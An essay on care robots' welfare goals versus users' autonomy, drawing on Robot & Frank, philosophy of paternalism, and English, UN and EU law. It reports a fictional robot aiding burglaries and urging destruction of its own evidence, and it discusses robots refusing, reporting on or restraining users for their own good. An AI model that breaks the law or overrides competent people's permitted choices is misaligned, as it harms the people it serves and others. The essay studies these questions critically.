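# Conflicts between a care robot's welfare goals and the autonomy and social norms of the people it serves

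## Care robots, wellbeing and the right to refuse help

A care robot helps look after a person at home, in a care home or in hospital, through physical help, reminders, monitoring or company. Its makers or buyers give it a welfare goal, meaning an outcome they think is good for the user, such as taking medicine on time or seeing friends. The user may not want that outcome, or may want it but object to how the robot pursues it. *Robot & Frank* (2012), a comedy-drama directed by Jake Schreier, depicts most forms of this conflict. Bioethicists, sociologists and literary scholars have written about the film, so it is a good first case.

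### The burglar and his robot

In the film *Robot & Frank*, Frank Weld is a retired cat burglar who has been to prison twice. He lives alone in a small town in New York State and is losing his memory. His son Hunter, tired of visiting every week, buys him a robot. Frank says he neither wants nor needs one, but Carol Levine writes in The Hastings Center's *Robot and Frank, and Maybe Me* that Hunter makes him choose between keeping the robot and moving to a "memory center". The robot stays. It cooks, cleans, gets Frank out of bed early, takes him for walks and plants a garden. The sociology website The Society Pages reproduces an exchange in which the robot warns Frank about gout when he reaches for an unhealthy drink. Frank says he does not have gout, and the robot replies that he does not have it yet.

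Frank warms to the robot when he learns that it can pick locks and has a database of local laws but no instruction to obey them. He proposes a burglary. The robot agrees for medical reasons, because planning gives Frank's days a focus. His health, which Christianity Today describes as the robot's paramount concern, improves. They steal an antique copy of *Don Quixote* from the library to please the librarian. Later they steal jewels from Jake, the rich young developer who is turning the library into a community centre without books.

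Between the two thefts, Frank's daughter Madison, who campaigns against robots, moves in and switches his off. The house falls into chaos, partly because Frank makes messes on purpose. He also shouts at her that she cannot turn the robot on and off "like he's a slave" (quoted in DeFalco, 2016, *Beyond Prosthetic Memory*). Madison gives in and turns it back on.

The robot suggests that Frank wipe its memory because its recordings could convict him. Groves (2013), in *Who and what is Robot?*, writes that Frank refuses as if the idea were repugnant. As the police close in, the robot urges him again. It tells him that it is not a person, only an advanced simulation, and repeats word for word what he once told it about the burglar's trade. Groves thinks this parroting persuades Frank because it shows him that his friend has no view of its own, but then wonders whether a real friend who wanted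 Frank to stay free would have put on exactly that performance. Frank reaches around the robot and presses the switch. He ends up in a care home, the outcome Hunter bought the robot to avoid.

### Four kinds of conflict

The film's story of a health robot and a stubborn old man contains four different conflicts, and a rule that settles one of them may not help with the others.

The robot's welfare goals conflict with Frank's own choices over the drink, the early mornings and the walks. Nobody but Frank is worse off if he stays in bed, so the most familiar reason for interfering with people, preventing harm to others, doesn't apply. A milder form of this conflict already exists in real life. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes Brian Marquis, a 59-year-old in New Hampshire with a brain injury and dementia, whose wheeled robot comes into the living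 room and asks whether he wants to exercise now, yes or no. He says yes, and its screen plays a workout video. It is harder to decide what the robot should do when he says no. It could drop the matter, ask again in ten minutes, or tell his wife, and each option treats his refusal differently.

A robot's welfare goals can also conflict with social norms, the shared expectations about how people should behave. If a robot announces in front of guests that its user is due a laxative, the reminder is accurate, legal and good for the user's health, but it humiliates the user. In a comic scene in the film, Frank and the librarian ask their two robots to make conversation at a party, and the library's robot replies that it has no function requiring it to talk to the other model. Frank's robot later explains that it only follows its programming and that helping Frank comes first. Norms about touch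 matter more than norms about small talk. The Korea Daily's *Care Robots* (2026) reports a Kyung Hee University survey of 104 people aged 65 and over, in which 31.7% named robots touching their body as a worry.

The burglaries set the user's welfare against the law and other people's rights. Frank wants to steal and stealing does him good, so he and the robot agree, but Jake and the library are harmed and have no say. Respecting the user's choices is therefore not enough, since a robot that respected every one of Frank's choices would still have picked the lock. Wiping the robot's memory is a further wrong of the same kind, because the police want it as evidence. It is unclear who should be held responsible. The Society Pages asks whether some blame belongs to the programmers who left out legal constraints, and a school lesson plan, TeachWithMovies' *ROBOT AND FRANK*, asks whether the robot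 is an accomplice or the manufacturer is liable.

The user's wishes can also conflict with those of whoever bought or programmed the robot. Hunter chose the machine and its health mission, and according to the lesson plan, it faces a memory wipe and reprogramming if it fails to keep Frank healthy, so it has to meet Hunter's standard even when it is pleasing Frank. Such a dispute may have little to do with Frank's welfare. DeFalco observes that the robot solves Hunter's problem of having to look after his father as much as it solves Frank's. Gemma Hughes remarks in Reuben College's *Ethics in Film presents Robot & Frank* that Madison's objection to robot care is ideological.

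The research literature has not settled such disputes either. In *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025) reviewed 248 publications and sorted what they found into hazards and opportunities. Conflicts between stakeholder groups fit neither category, and the reviewers listed them separately as unsettled questions.

### What care robots do in 2026

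Real care robots do much less than Frank's, which does nearly everything a live-in carer would do. Most robots in health care perform a single function, such as delivering medicines between wards, disinfecting rooms or moving a patient from bed to chair, according to *VLM-based multi-agent architecture for multifunctional robotic health attendant (RHA)* (2026). For older people at home, the technology is best at monitoring and prompting. In Robohub's *Could robots help tackle loneliness?* (2026), Maria Jose Galvez Trigo and Paul Willis of Cardiff University give the examples of detecting a fall and alerting someone, or encouraging a person to phone a friend. The companion robots now on trial in British homes and care homes cannot help people up after a fall, wash them or dress them.

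Robots that give physical help are advancing in laboratories and pilot projects. A Cornell University team left a feeding robot in a home for a month, The Korea Daily reports, and researchers at Waseda University in Tokyo are working on humanoids that dress people and change their posture in bed. Humanoids have improved quickly. Joydeep Biswas, a roboticist at the University of Texas at Austin, told AIhub (2026) that they fall over less than they did and that most now walk using learned controllers. Biswas still thinks they are rarely the right solution for a job, because a wheeled base is stable and makes movement far easier to plan. A humanoid that trips is also a danger to a frail person nearby.

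The best-known home model, NEO from the company 1X, costs $20,000 or $499 a month and was due in American homes at the end of 2026. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, adds that human operators will at first control it remotely for some tasks, which has raised privacy concerns.

Robots' conversational abilities have advanced faster. Companion robots are care robots that mainly provide conversation, company or comfort. Recent ones, such as the tabletop ElliQ, run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text to reply to almost anything a person says. These models can also turn speech into action. In *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities*, Liu, Vu and Liu (2026) built a robot that follows a resident around, works out from a spoken request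 where the resident wants to go, and escorts them there. A second model interprets images to watch for falls and abnormal postures, and triggers an emergency response.

Another project is putting Amazon smart speakers with a language-model program called Robin into the apartments of older people who live independently. *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents* (2026) describes the project as part of a wider shift from devices that wait for a command to "proactive" ones.

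That shift matters more here than the progress in walking. A speaker that talks only when spoken to can hardly nag, but one that starts the conversation can remind, coax and raise the subject again later. For most users in 2026, then, a robot that watches and persuades is a more immediate concern than one that uses physical force. The Korean survey suggests that even watching can be awkward, because the help respondents most often wanted was a safety check while they used the bathroom or bathed, when privacy matters most.

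### Autonomy, independence, capacity and paternalism

Autonomy is a person's control over their own life and choices, including choices others think unwise. For example, a woman with diabetes exercises autonomy when she eats the cake at her granddaughter's wedding, knowing the risks.

Autonomy is different from independence, the ability to do things without help, though people often confuse the two. A man who can still button his own shirt, slowly and with some pain, may prefer to have a robot do it so that he has energy left for chess. A robot that holds back to keep his fingers nimble protects his independence but goes against his autonomy. Care staff face this choice daily, and a designer who writes "promote independence" into a specification has already favoured independence over autonomy. Independence can also mean relying less on people or less on technology. Leineweber and colleagues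 found that some authors expect robots to make people less dependent on other people, while others expect people to become dependent on the technology, with serious trouble when it breaks down.

Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision. A person can have capacity for one decision and lack it for another, so someone with dementia may be able to choose between soup and a sandwich but unable to consent to an operation. Frank's capacity is hard to judge because he can plan a burglary but cannot remember that his favourite restaurant closed years ago. His skill at planning does not prove that he has capacity for the decision to steal. He would also have to understand and weigh what happens if the police catch him, and the film does not make clear whether he can.

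Paternalism means interfering with a person's choice, or working around it, for that person's own good. A robot interferes if it refuses to fetch someone's whisky, and works around the choice if it falsely reports that the bottle is empty. Soft paternalism is limited to choices that are not informed, voluntary or competent, as when a man forgets he has taken his heart medicine and a robot stops him from taking a second dose. Hard paternalism extends to choices that meet all three conditions, as when a robot locks up the cigarettes of a smoker who understands the risk and wants to smoke. Few people object to stopping the second dose, but philosophers often disagree about locking up the cigarettes.

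### Three views of wellbeing

All of this assumes that somebody knows what is good for the user. Philosophers commonly divide theories of wellbeing into three kinds, which define it as pleasure, satisfied desires, or a list of objective goods. Each would give a robot a different goal on, for example, a morning when Frank refuses to get up for his walk.

If wellbeing is pleasure and the absence of suffering, the robot should try to make Frank feel as good as possible in total over the years he has left. The walk matters only if he will enjoy it or if it spares him pain later, and if planning a burglary makes him happier, the robot should help him plan it. One difficulty with this view is that feelings are hard to measure. Galvez Trigo and Willis cite a review of systems that recognize emotion from faces, which did worst on older faces, with anger and neutral expressions among the least reliable.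 Another difficulty is that comfort counts just as much when it rests on a mistake. DeFalco relays a report that a few nursing-home residents seemed to think Paro, a furry robotic seal, was a real animal, which on this view is not a problem as long as they stay happy.

If wellbeing is getting what one wants, the robot should apparently drop the walk, since Frank does not want to go. He also said at first that he did not want a robot. But he does want to keep living in his own house, and the walk may help with that, so the robot has to rank his desires before it can serve them. Many defenders of this view count only the desires a person would have if well informed and thinking clearly. This version can justify the walk, but it gives a great deal of power to whoever decides what a well-informed Frank would want.

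On the desire view, Frank's wellbeing also depends on things he may never feel. He wants the robot's memory to survive, so wiping it would make him worse off even if, with his own memory failing, he soon forgot the loss and felt no grief over it.

On the objective view, some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them, usually including health, knowledge, friendship and worthwhile activity. The walk is therefore good for Frank even if he hates it. The film's robot is closest to this view, but its list contains only health. Hughes notes that the robot and Frank have different ideas of meaningful activity: the robot creates a garden and Frank plans robberies. The robot treats the two activities as equivalent stimulation, while Frank sees gardening as a chore and robbery as his life's work. A fuller list would need to account for that difference.

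Leineweber and colleagues record a common complaint that companion robots meet emotional needs only superficially. The objective view also makes the best sense of this complaint, because on the other two views a user who feels content and wants nothing more has lost nothing. In the Korean survey, 29.8% of the older respondents worried that fewer people would visit them. A defender of objective goods can count having fewer visitors as a loss even for someone who no longer minds.

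If designers don't choose between these targets, a robot will probably pursue whatever its sensors can count. Steps walked, pills taken and hours slept are easy for a machine to log, but moods are hard, and the worth of a friendship is harder still.

Choosing the right target would not settle what the robot may do to pursue it. Even if the walk were good for Frank on all three views, he could still be entitled to stay in bed. In an essay for The Hastings Center, Levine takes a position many people might share. She would happily have a robot like Frank's to cook, go for walks and guide her through her yoga if no human companion were available. But she rejects outright a house full of sensors and an all-seeing camera, there "to protect me from myself".

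## Philosophical arguments for and against overriding a person for their own good

Levine's objection to being protected from herself echoes John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that society may use force against a competent adult only to prevent harm to other people, which philosophers call the harm principle. The person's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". One of his reasons was that adults usually know their own circumstances and feelings much better than the people who interfere, so interference tends to go wrong. He also thought that choosing for oneself is part of a good life, even when the choice turns out badly.

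The principle restricts force, but Mill says that people may reason with a man who is harming himself, persuade him and even entreat him. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may also pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is merely risky, the passer-by should warn him and then let him cross, unless he is a child, delirious or too distracted to think. Mill also exempts people who still need others to take care of them, by which he means the young, whose judgement has not matured. Nearly everyone with a care robot needs care too, but a physical problem such as a bad hip does not impair a person's judgement.

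The American philosopher Gerald Dworkin defined paternalism more exactly in his *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry, which sets three conditions. One party's act or omission interferes with another's liberty or autonomy, the other person has not consented, and the only motive is to improve that person's welfare or otherwise promote their good. If a son has the robot hide his parent's whisky to save money, the third condition is not met, so he is not acting paternalistically.

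In "Paternalism" (1972), Dworkin argued that some paternalism is justified because sensible people know they are sometimes careless or tempted, and would agree in advance to limited protection. Odysseus did this when he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he said later. Dworkin added that whoever interferes carries the burden of proof and must choose the method that restricts liberty least.

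Joel Feinberg developed the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in *Harm to Self* (1986). On Feinberg's account, a soft paternalist may step in briefly to find out whether dangerous conduct is voluntary. The standard of voluntariness rises with the danger, so a robot would have no reason to question a user who asks for a third biscuit but could question one who asks for a month's supply of sleeping pills. Once an adult has met that standard, Feinberg sides with Mill and treats the person as sovereign over their own life, much as a nation is over its territory. The permission to check is especially useful for robots, which are poor judges of people. It allows a robot to stop and ask a man whether he remembers taking his heart pill an hour ago.

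### From a reminder to a locked door

A robot can pursue a welfare goal in many ways, from stating a fact to using physical force. The harder an action is to ignore or undo, the more justification it generally needs.

Informing someone needs the least justification. A robot that tells a woman her bath is about to overflow only has to be right, and to tell her before it tells anyone else. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, apply this to missed medicine, where the sensor could alert the user instead of a remote carer and leave her free to take the tablets or not. Repeated reminders are harder to justify. The tenth gives no new information and only adds pressure, so the user should be able to switch it off. Sorell and Draper would let users disable a robot's prompts to use a walking frame, and perhaps turn them on again later.

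Persuasion is acceptable on Mill's view if it works through reasons that the user can hear and reject. A nudge, which steers people by slightly changing how a choice appears to them, may work without their noticing. Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, relay a worry that users misplace their trust in health apps that influence them this way. It is harder to say whether Mill's view permits emotional pressure. Roboticists in Siena designed a tablet face for the robot that Sorell and Draper studied. The face shows "displeasure" when the user is impatient or too insistent, to help isolated people keep up their social skills. Sorell and Draper defend autonomy, but they make the paternalistic concession that this might do users good even if they don't much like it.

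Withholding help is the most disputed step. Suppose a man who cannot stand up asks for a whisky and the robot declines to bring it. One could argue that the robot has not interfered with him, since it has not moved the bottle and he is no worse off than he would be without a robot. A friend might also decline to pour the drink, and few people would call that coercion.

This argument fails for most users who depend on a robot. Dworkin's definition of paternalism covers omissions, and here the robot's refusal to pour determines whether the man drinks. Having no robot is not always the right comparison, because without one he might have had a carer who poured the whisky. The comparison with a friend is also poor, because a friend who refuses is using their own freedom, perhaps for reasons of conscience, and a robot has no conscience to protect. The robot's maker or the health service that paid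 for it might have an objection of conscience, but then they owe the man an explanation before the robot arrives. If he can walk to the cupboard himself, though, the refusal only means a little more effort for him and is hardly worse than a reminder.

Sorell and Draper are more permissive. They write that a robot does not necessarily work against a user's autonomy by refusing to do what she could reasonably do herself, or what it might be good for her to do herself. But refusing because the effort would be good for her is hard paternalism if she understands the benefit and still wants help, like the man who would rather save his energy for chess than button his own shirt.

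Reporting involves another person, and the user cannot take it back. A daughter who learns of a third fall may start looking at care homes, so one message can take away more of a user's freedom than locking a cupboard overnight. The ranking of interventions is therefore only approximate. Sorell and Draper say that robots should not normally report to outsiders without permission, but that a robot may sometimes have to report a fall against the user's wishes. This is easy to accept if the user is unconscious, but much harder if she is sitting on the floor, talking sensibly and telling the robot to keep quiet, especially as Sorell and Draper also suggest that competent users should decide what counts as an emergency.

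Restraint needs the strongest justification. The harm should be serious and imminent, with good evidence that the user does not understand it or want to risk it, and there should be no time for anything gentler. *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care* (2012) gives the example of an elderly person who opens a drawer of sharp kitchen knives. It would be inappropriate for a carer to jump on most people who did this, but if the person had a diagnosis of severe suicidal tendencies, the carer might even have a duty to. A robot's camera would record the same movement in both cases, so the robot would need information about the person's history to distinguish them.

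### Sorell and Draper's six values

Sorell and Draper developed their framework for ACCOMPANY, a European Union project that adapted a robot called Care-O-bot as a home companion for older people. The framework covers frail or isolated users who have capacity, and it starts from a comparison with younger adults. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but her disapproval does not normally decide whom he may see. Sorell and Draper ask what about old age would change this, and they find that stiff joints and ordinary forgetfulness do not. They then list six values that a robot's design should promote:

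- autonomy, or setting one's own goals and choosing the means to them;
- independence, or carrying out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
- enablement, or having access to the means;
- safety, or being able to avoid pain and harm easily;
- privacy, or being able to pursue one's goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones and safe access to strangers one chooses to meet.

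For Sorell and Draper, autonomy normally comes first when it conflicts with other values, even safety. If a woman would rather have bruises for a week than stay in her chair or use a walker, the robot should not interfere. They admit that a fall that is minor at 45 may be serious at 90, but they still want a high threshold for interference, because a cautious safety regime could leave a frail person with hardly any choices.

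Autonomy also shapes how the other values apply. A robot may shut off the water in a flood without asking, but it should then ask the user, not a relative, what to do next. Social contact is good for health, but the user should decide with whom, since otherwise the robot may help other people meddle in the user's life.

The main exception is a request that would kill the user. In *Granny and the robots*, Sharkey and Sharkey (2012) ask whether a robot should obey an old person who tells it to throw them off the balcony. Sorell and Draper say no, even if the request is competent, because the robot could not normally tell that it was. This is close to Feinberg's soft paternalism, with the robot's poor judgement as the reason for caution. But the robot would also be unable to judge whether a request for a fourth drink was competent, so only the size and permanence of the harm limit the exception.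 Sorell and Draper do not say exactly where major harm begins. They place excessive eating, drinking and smoking somewhere between minor and major harm and do not resolve those cases.

In rehabilitation, physiotherapists coax patients through uncomfortable movements, and sometimes coerce them. Whether a care robot may do the same could depend on what the user accepted when it was installed. If someone ignores a publicly funded exercise machine, the funder can fairly take it back. A user would lose much more if the funder took back a robot that also fetches, carries and keeps her company, so the threat of removal puts heavy pressure on her to comply.

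### Less freedom now for more later

Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude in *Care, monitoring, and companionship* that it can be right to limit older people's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. They base this mostly on what focus groups told them and argue for it only briefly, but a fuller case is easy to make. A woman who breaks her hip may become unable to climb her stairs and then have to leave her house, losing most of the choices that filled her day. If autonomy is what matters, some pressure to use a walking frame seems a small restriction in exchange for years more of it. Mill argued similarly that people may not sell themselves into slavery, because they would be giving up the very freedom that justified letting them choose.

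This argument would permit too much. Nearly every health rule protects somebody's future choices, so a robot could use the argument to forbid cake, whisky and late nights. The benefit to each person is also uncertain. If compulsory walking frames cut the yearly risk of a serious fall from 10% to 7% (invented figures), then of every 100 people, three would avoid a serious fall, seven would have one anyway and 90 would not have had one even without the frame. All 100 would lose the daily choice of whether to use it. An 88-year-old may also care more about this summer than about her freedom at 93. And if autonomy is a kind of sovereignty, as Feinberg thought, others may not violate it now to increase it later, just as nobody may invade a country to give it more self-government afterwards.

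The argument for overriding a user is much stronger when she has asked for it in advance. A woman leaving hospital after a stroke might tell her robot to insist on her exercises for 12 weeks however much she complains, as Odysseus ordered his crew to keep him tied to the mast however much he begged. If she calmly says in week five that she has changed her mind, and she has the capacity to decide, the robot should probably follow her present decision, perhaps after waiting a day in case she was just having a bad morning.

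### Authoritarian robotics

Sharkey and Sharkey warn that using robots to protect old people could start a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". Few people would object if a robot turned off a cooker that its user had forgotten. The robot might also gently hold back a woman who is about to climb on a chair to reach a cupboard, or take fattening food away from her. A smart home could lock the door when she tries to leave her room. Eventually, an old person could be imprisoned at home without a trial.

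The slippery-slope argument against letting a care robot override people is stronger than many such arguments because it gives reasons to expect one kind of intervention to lead to others. Each has the same justification, predicted harm, and a robot that can hold a person's arm already has most of what it needs to take away a biscuit. The people who write the rules will also hear about every accident, but hardly ever about the outings a robot prevented.

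Sharkey and Sharkey suggest that a robot perhaps ought to stop someone who is about to walk into heavy traffic. This is close to Mill's example of stopping a person who doesn't know that a bridge is unsafe, since the walker has probably not seen the cars. But Sharkey and Sharkey doubt whether a machine can reliably recognize danger. Better sensors would resolve only part of that doubt. Even if a robot correctly calculated that a woman climbing on a chair to reach her jam had a one in 200 chance of falling, she could still be entitled to get it herself.

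One proposed model is a smart home, without a robot, that engineers built for a man with dementia. The system turned off the cooker or taps if he left them running, but he could override it. If he went near the front door at night, it played a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed. If he went out anyway, it alerted care staff in the building. His sleep and continence improved. However, this is a single case. Designing the system took detailed records of his behaviour and long consultation with his daughter and care workers, which a company selling thousands of identical robots may not want to pay for.

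### Happiness in a robot nursing home

A user's happiness, like their safety, might compete with their choices. Sparrow (2015), in *Robots in aged care*, imagines a windowless nursing home that robots run alone. The beds turn the residents, a machine bathes them, and they laugh and chat with their robot companions. No outsider has entered for five years before the narrator arrives. Sparrow calls the place a dystopia, even though he grants that the residents may be happier than they would be with stressed and sometimes rude human staff.

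Sparrow takes the objective view of wellbeing. He argues that if happiness were the measure, it would be good care to strap people to their beds and keep them in ecstasy on morphine. He also rejects satisfied desires as a measure, partly because people in miserable situations learn to want less. In his view, the residents lack recognition, which is being acknowledged by others as particular, valued members of a community, and respect, which is having their aims count equally with everyone else's. Sparrow holds that both consist in relationships between people, so a robot can only imitate them.

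One argument for designing care robots to promote happiness rather than objective goods is that people disagree about what those goods are, whereas a carer can often see whether a resident is laughing or crying. If a woman with severe dementia cannot tell a robot from a nurse, a good that she will never notice seems a poor reason to take away a companion she enjoys. Sparrow maintains that even she has a better life when people recognize and respect her. That is a more convincing reason to send her more visitors than to remove the robot.

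Sparrow's theory says that a person can be wrong about her own interests, but it doesn't let robots override people freely. It counts respect as part of welfare, so a robot that forces a walk on an unwilling woman damages part of the welfare it is there to promote. Sparrow mainly criticizes the people who develop and fund the robots. He answers the objection that residents might freely choose robot care by arguing that they choose from the options they have. If a country invests in robots instead of care workers' wages, its old people may accept a robot because the alternative is no help.

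### María and her son

Ghosh and colleagues approach paternalism from disability studies. Their main example is María, who has difficulties with memory, vision and balance after a stroke. She lives alone and refuses a visiting nurse or a move to assisted living. Her son Matthew, who lives several hours away and fears a second stroke, offers her a robot that would monitor her health and send him alerts. María thinks the robot is unnecessary and dislikes the idea.

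Their definition of paternalism covers any robot involved in an action meant to benefit a user who does not know the aim or does not want it. By that definition, the robot's mere presence would be paternalistic if Matthew imposed it, and so would every alert it sent without María's consent. How the robot helps also matters, so María might welcome help with her health and still reject the alerts. They use "ableist paternalism" for the assumption that disabled people need help, rescue or supervision just because they are disabled. This assumption can shape a machine's design before anyone uses it. Their example is stair-climbing wheelchairs, which are impressive but impractical and leave the building as inaccessible as before.

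Matthew can fairly reply that his mother's risk of another stroke is real and that he would worry about anyone in her position. Sorell and Draper's comparison with younger adults is a way to check whether the risk is his reason. If he had a 45-year-old brother with a heart condition who lived alone and went climbing, would he press a monitoring robot on him? If not, his reason probably has more to do with María's age or disability than with the risk. Her memory problems do raise the question of whether she has the capacity to make this decision, for which the law has its own tests, but forgetting things does not prove that she lacks it. If she has capacity, she may send the robot back, though Matthew may still offer it and plead with her to accept it.

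Ghosh and colleagues want the two of them to decide together but do not say what should happen if they cannot agree. Their approach fits a relational view of autonomy, on which people develop and exercise control over their lives through their relationships. On this view, needing other people is compatible with autonomy, and isolation can damage it. The Austrian Bioethics Commission's *Robots in the Care of Older People* (2018) cites a project in which older women were more interested in interdependence than in independence and saw themselves as active contributors to their relationships with caregivers. The robot's effect on María's relationship with her son therefore matters. Automatic alerts might replace his phone calls, but if she could use the robot to ring him whenever she liked, they might talk more often.

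Li (2022), in *Reconceptualizing Autonomy in Elderly Care in the Robot Era*, also defends a relational view and points out that supporting a person's autonomy in one respect can restrict it in another. A robot that stops a confused user from leaving the building may support her autonomy by taking over a decision she cannot make safely, but it also takes away a free choice. Li would also count the autonomy of nurses and other caregivers, which most writers on care robots overlook.

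The term "relational" could become a euphemism for letting the family decide. Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their framework is too individualistic and ignores how hard carers work. They reply that the users they have in mind are only moderately disabled, and that carers who want a veto must make the case for one. Jenkins and Draper give carers more weight and think that carers' interests should sometimes outweigh an older person's trivial ones. That may be right, but interfering with María for Matthew's sake is not paternalism, and he should be honest that it is for his own benefit.

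### A robot's paternalism and a nurse's

The Bioethics Commission asks whether being controlled by a robot differs from being controlled by an authoritarian nurse. It suggests that people can at least understand a nurse's control directly, while a machine controls them without their knowledge. This is a good objection to a robot that secretly limits a person's wine. It is weaker against a robot that announces what it is refusing and why, and nurses can hide things too.

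A robot may be better than a human carer in some respects. Sharkey and Sharkey quote a woman whose husband spent an hour and a half in hospital asking for a bottle to urinate in. The nurse told her not to worry, because they would have changed the sheets. A robotic wheelchair he controlled himself could have taken him to the toilet. Leineweber and colleagues also report the argument that robots may avoid some human bias, because they behave the same way whatever a person's age, race or gender.

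But using the same rule everywhere spreads the harm when the rule is bad. A nurse who is too strict about wine affects the patients on one ward, while a manufacturer that sets a two-glass limit can impose it in thousands of homes overnight. The manufacturer can also correct its mistake in all those homes at once, which isn't possible with individual nurses.

It is also harder to find the person responsible when a robot overrides someone. Ghosh and colleagues call this "robot-mediated" paternalism because robots cannot form the intentions behind human paternalism, so any judgement has to include the people who designed the behaviour. Dworkin's definition supports a similar conclusion: it depends on the motive for interfering, so the paternalist is whoever set the rule. María can argue with a nurse, who may give in, but she has never met the engineer who chose the threshold for an alert, and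 Matthew may have changed it since.

A nurse who knows María can often tell a bad mood from a settled decision, and can adjust. A caregiver in Suzhou, China, told Li about a robot for urination and defecation that rubbed users' skin and worked only if they lay still in a particular position. The robot restrained them because of this technical limit, presumably not because anyone had decided that lying still was good for them. The staff ended up doing the job themselves.

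Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people are unfree whenever someone else has the power to interfere with them arbitrarily, even if that person is kind and never uses that power. This suggests a further difference between a nurse and a robot. A nurse's power over María mostly ends with the shift, but the maker of a connected robot can change what it will refuse to do for as long as she owns it.

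If María has capacity and has said no, overriding her is the same wrong whether a nurse or a robot does it. But she can complain about a nurse to the ward manager, while with a robot she needs either a setting she can change herself or a named person at the company who has to answer her.

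## What the law says about refusal, manipulation and helping a user break the law

Legislators had nurses, chatbots or factory machines in mind when they wrote most of the law that now governs care robots. If María lived in England or Wales, her right to send the robot back would depend on the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which was written for human carers.

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* (2005) opens with five principles. Carers must assume that a person has capacity until someone shows that she probably lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she cannot. The Act's official notes give as examples finding somewhere she feels comfortable and bringing in an expert to help her express her views. Carers may not treat her as unable to decide "merely because" her decision is unwise. If she does lack capacity, anyone who decides for her must act in her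 best interests, and must first consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

A person lacks capacity under the Act only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. She needs all four abilities, but she only has to retain the information briefly, which helps many people with dementia meet the test.

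### A refused tablet

In an invented case, Joan is 81, has mild dementia and lives alone with a robot that reminds her every morning to take a blood-pressure tablet. One morning she tells it to leave her alone.

Her reason matters a lot. Perhaps the tablets make her dizzy, and she would rather accept a higher risk of a stroke than spend every morning in a chair. If she can explain both risks, she very probably has capacity and can refuse the tablets. Her doctor can suggest a different drug and her daughter can plead with her, but the robot should stop reminding her if she wants it to.

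But if Joan says she has already taken the tablet and it is still in the box, she is missing a fact rather than making an unwise decision. The robot should tell her the tablet is still there, show her the box and maybe try again after breakfast, when she is more alert. If she still cannot keep in mind that today's tablet is in the box, someone has to assess her capacity.

That someone has to be a person. The Act protects carers from liability for treating Joan without her consent only if they have taken reasonable steps to check her capacity, and reasonably believe that she lacks it and that the treatment is in her best interests. English law does not treat a robot as a person who can hold such a belief, and the robot's maker has never met Joan. The robot's record of her confused answers may be a good reason for a nurse to visit, but it cannot replace that visit.

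Best interests are also wider than medical interests. Cheshire East Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide for residents, lists the person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values, along with the views of people close to them. If Joan avoided tablets all her life, that counts against giving her this one. Joan's daughter should be able to give an opinion, but she can decide only if Joan granted her a lasting power of attorney for health or a court appointed her as deputy.

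The less restrictive option might be to move the reminder to coincide with a care worker's visit. Hiding the tablet in jam would be far more intrusive. Locking the front door until Joan swallowed the tablet would be restraint, which the Act allows only when it is necessary to prevent harm to her and proportionate to how likely and serious the harm is. The risk from missing one blood-pressure tablet would hardly justify locking her in.

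### Supported decisions under the UN convention

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities (2006) gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with everyone else. It also requires states to provide whatever support disabled people need to exercise that capacity. Legal capacity is the standing to make decisions that others must respect, as distinct from mental capacity, the ability to make decisions.

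The UN committee that monitors the convention argued in its *General Comment No. 1* (2014) that poor decision-making skills never justify taking away someone's legal capacity. It wants states to replace substituted decisions, in which another person decides according to the disabled person's supposed best interests, with supported decisions. If serious efforts to find out what the person wants fail, the supporters should follow the best interpretation of her will and preferences.

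This approach and the English Act both favour showing Joan the box, trying again later and perhaps ringing the pharmacist. They differ if all the support fails and she still pushes the tablet away. Under the Act, a carer may weigh her wishes and decide that she should have the tablet anyway, whereas on the committee's reading her refusal stands unless it does not reflect what she really wants.

That exception could be large. Joan may have said for 20 years that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, and still refuse the tablet today. Article 12 does not rank a lasting wish above or below a present one. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group, argued in 2014 that the convention does not require states to abolish best-interests decisions, although it thought the English Act fell short in other ways.

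The United Kingdom ratified the convention in 2009, but Parliament has not made it part of domestic law, so Joan could not sue under Article 12 in an English court. Designers can still learn from it to put more work into explaining a choice than into detecting who is unfit to make it.

### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

The EU's AI Act restricts how a machine may influence people, whether or not they have capacity. Article 5 bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. It also bans systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

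The bans in the EU AI Act have applied since February 2025. Breaking them can lead to a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed many of its other duties, but the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that the amendment did not roll back anything already in force. The Act does not apply to a robot that is sold and used only in Britain.

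The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) distinguish lawful persuasion from prohibited practices, though they are not binding (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*). According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a system's persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system operates transparently, helps people give free and informed consent, and complies with other relevant law. The law firm Wiggin reports that examples of prohibited practices include personalised scams aimed at older people and mental-health chatbots that exploit their users' vulnerability.

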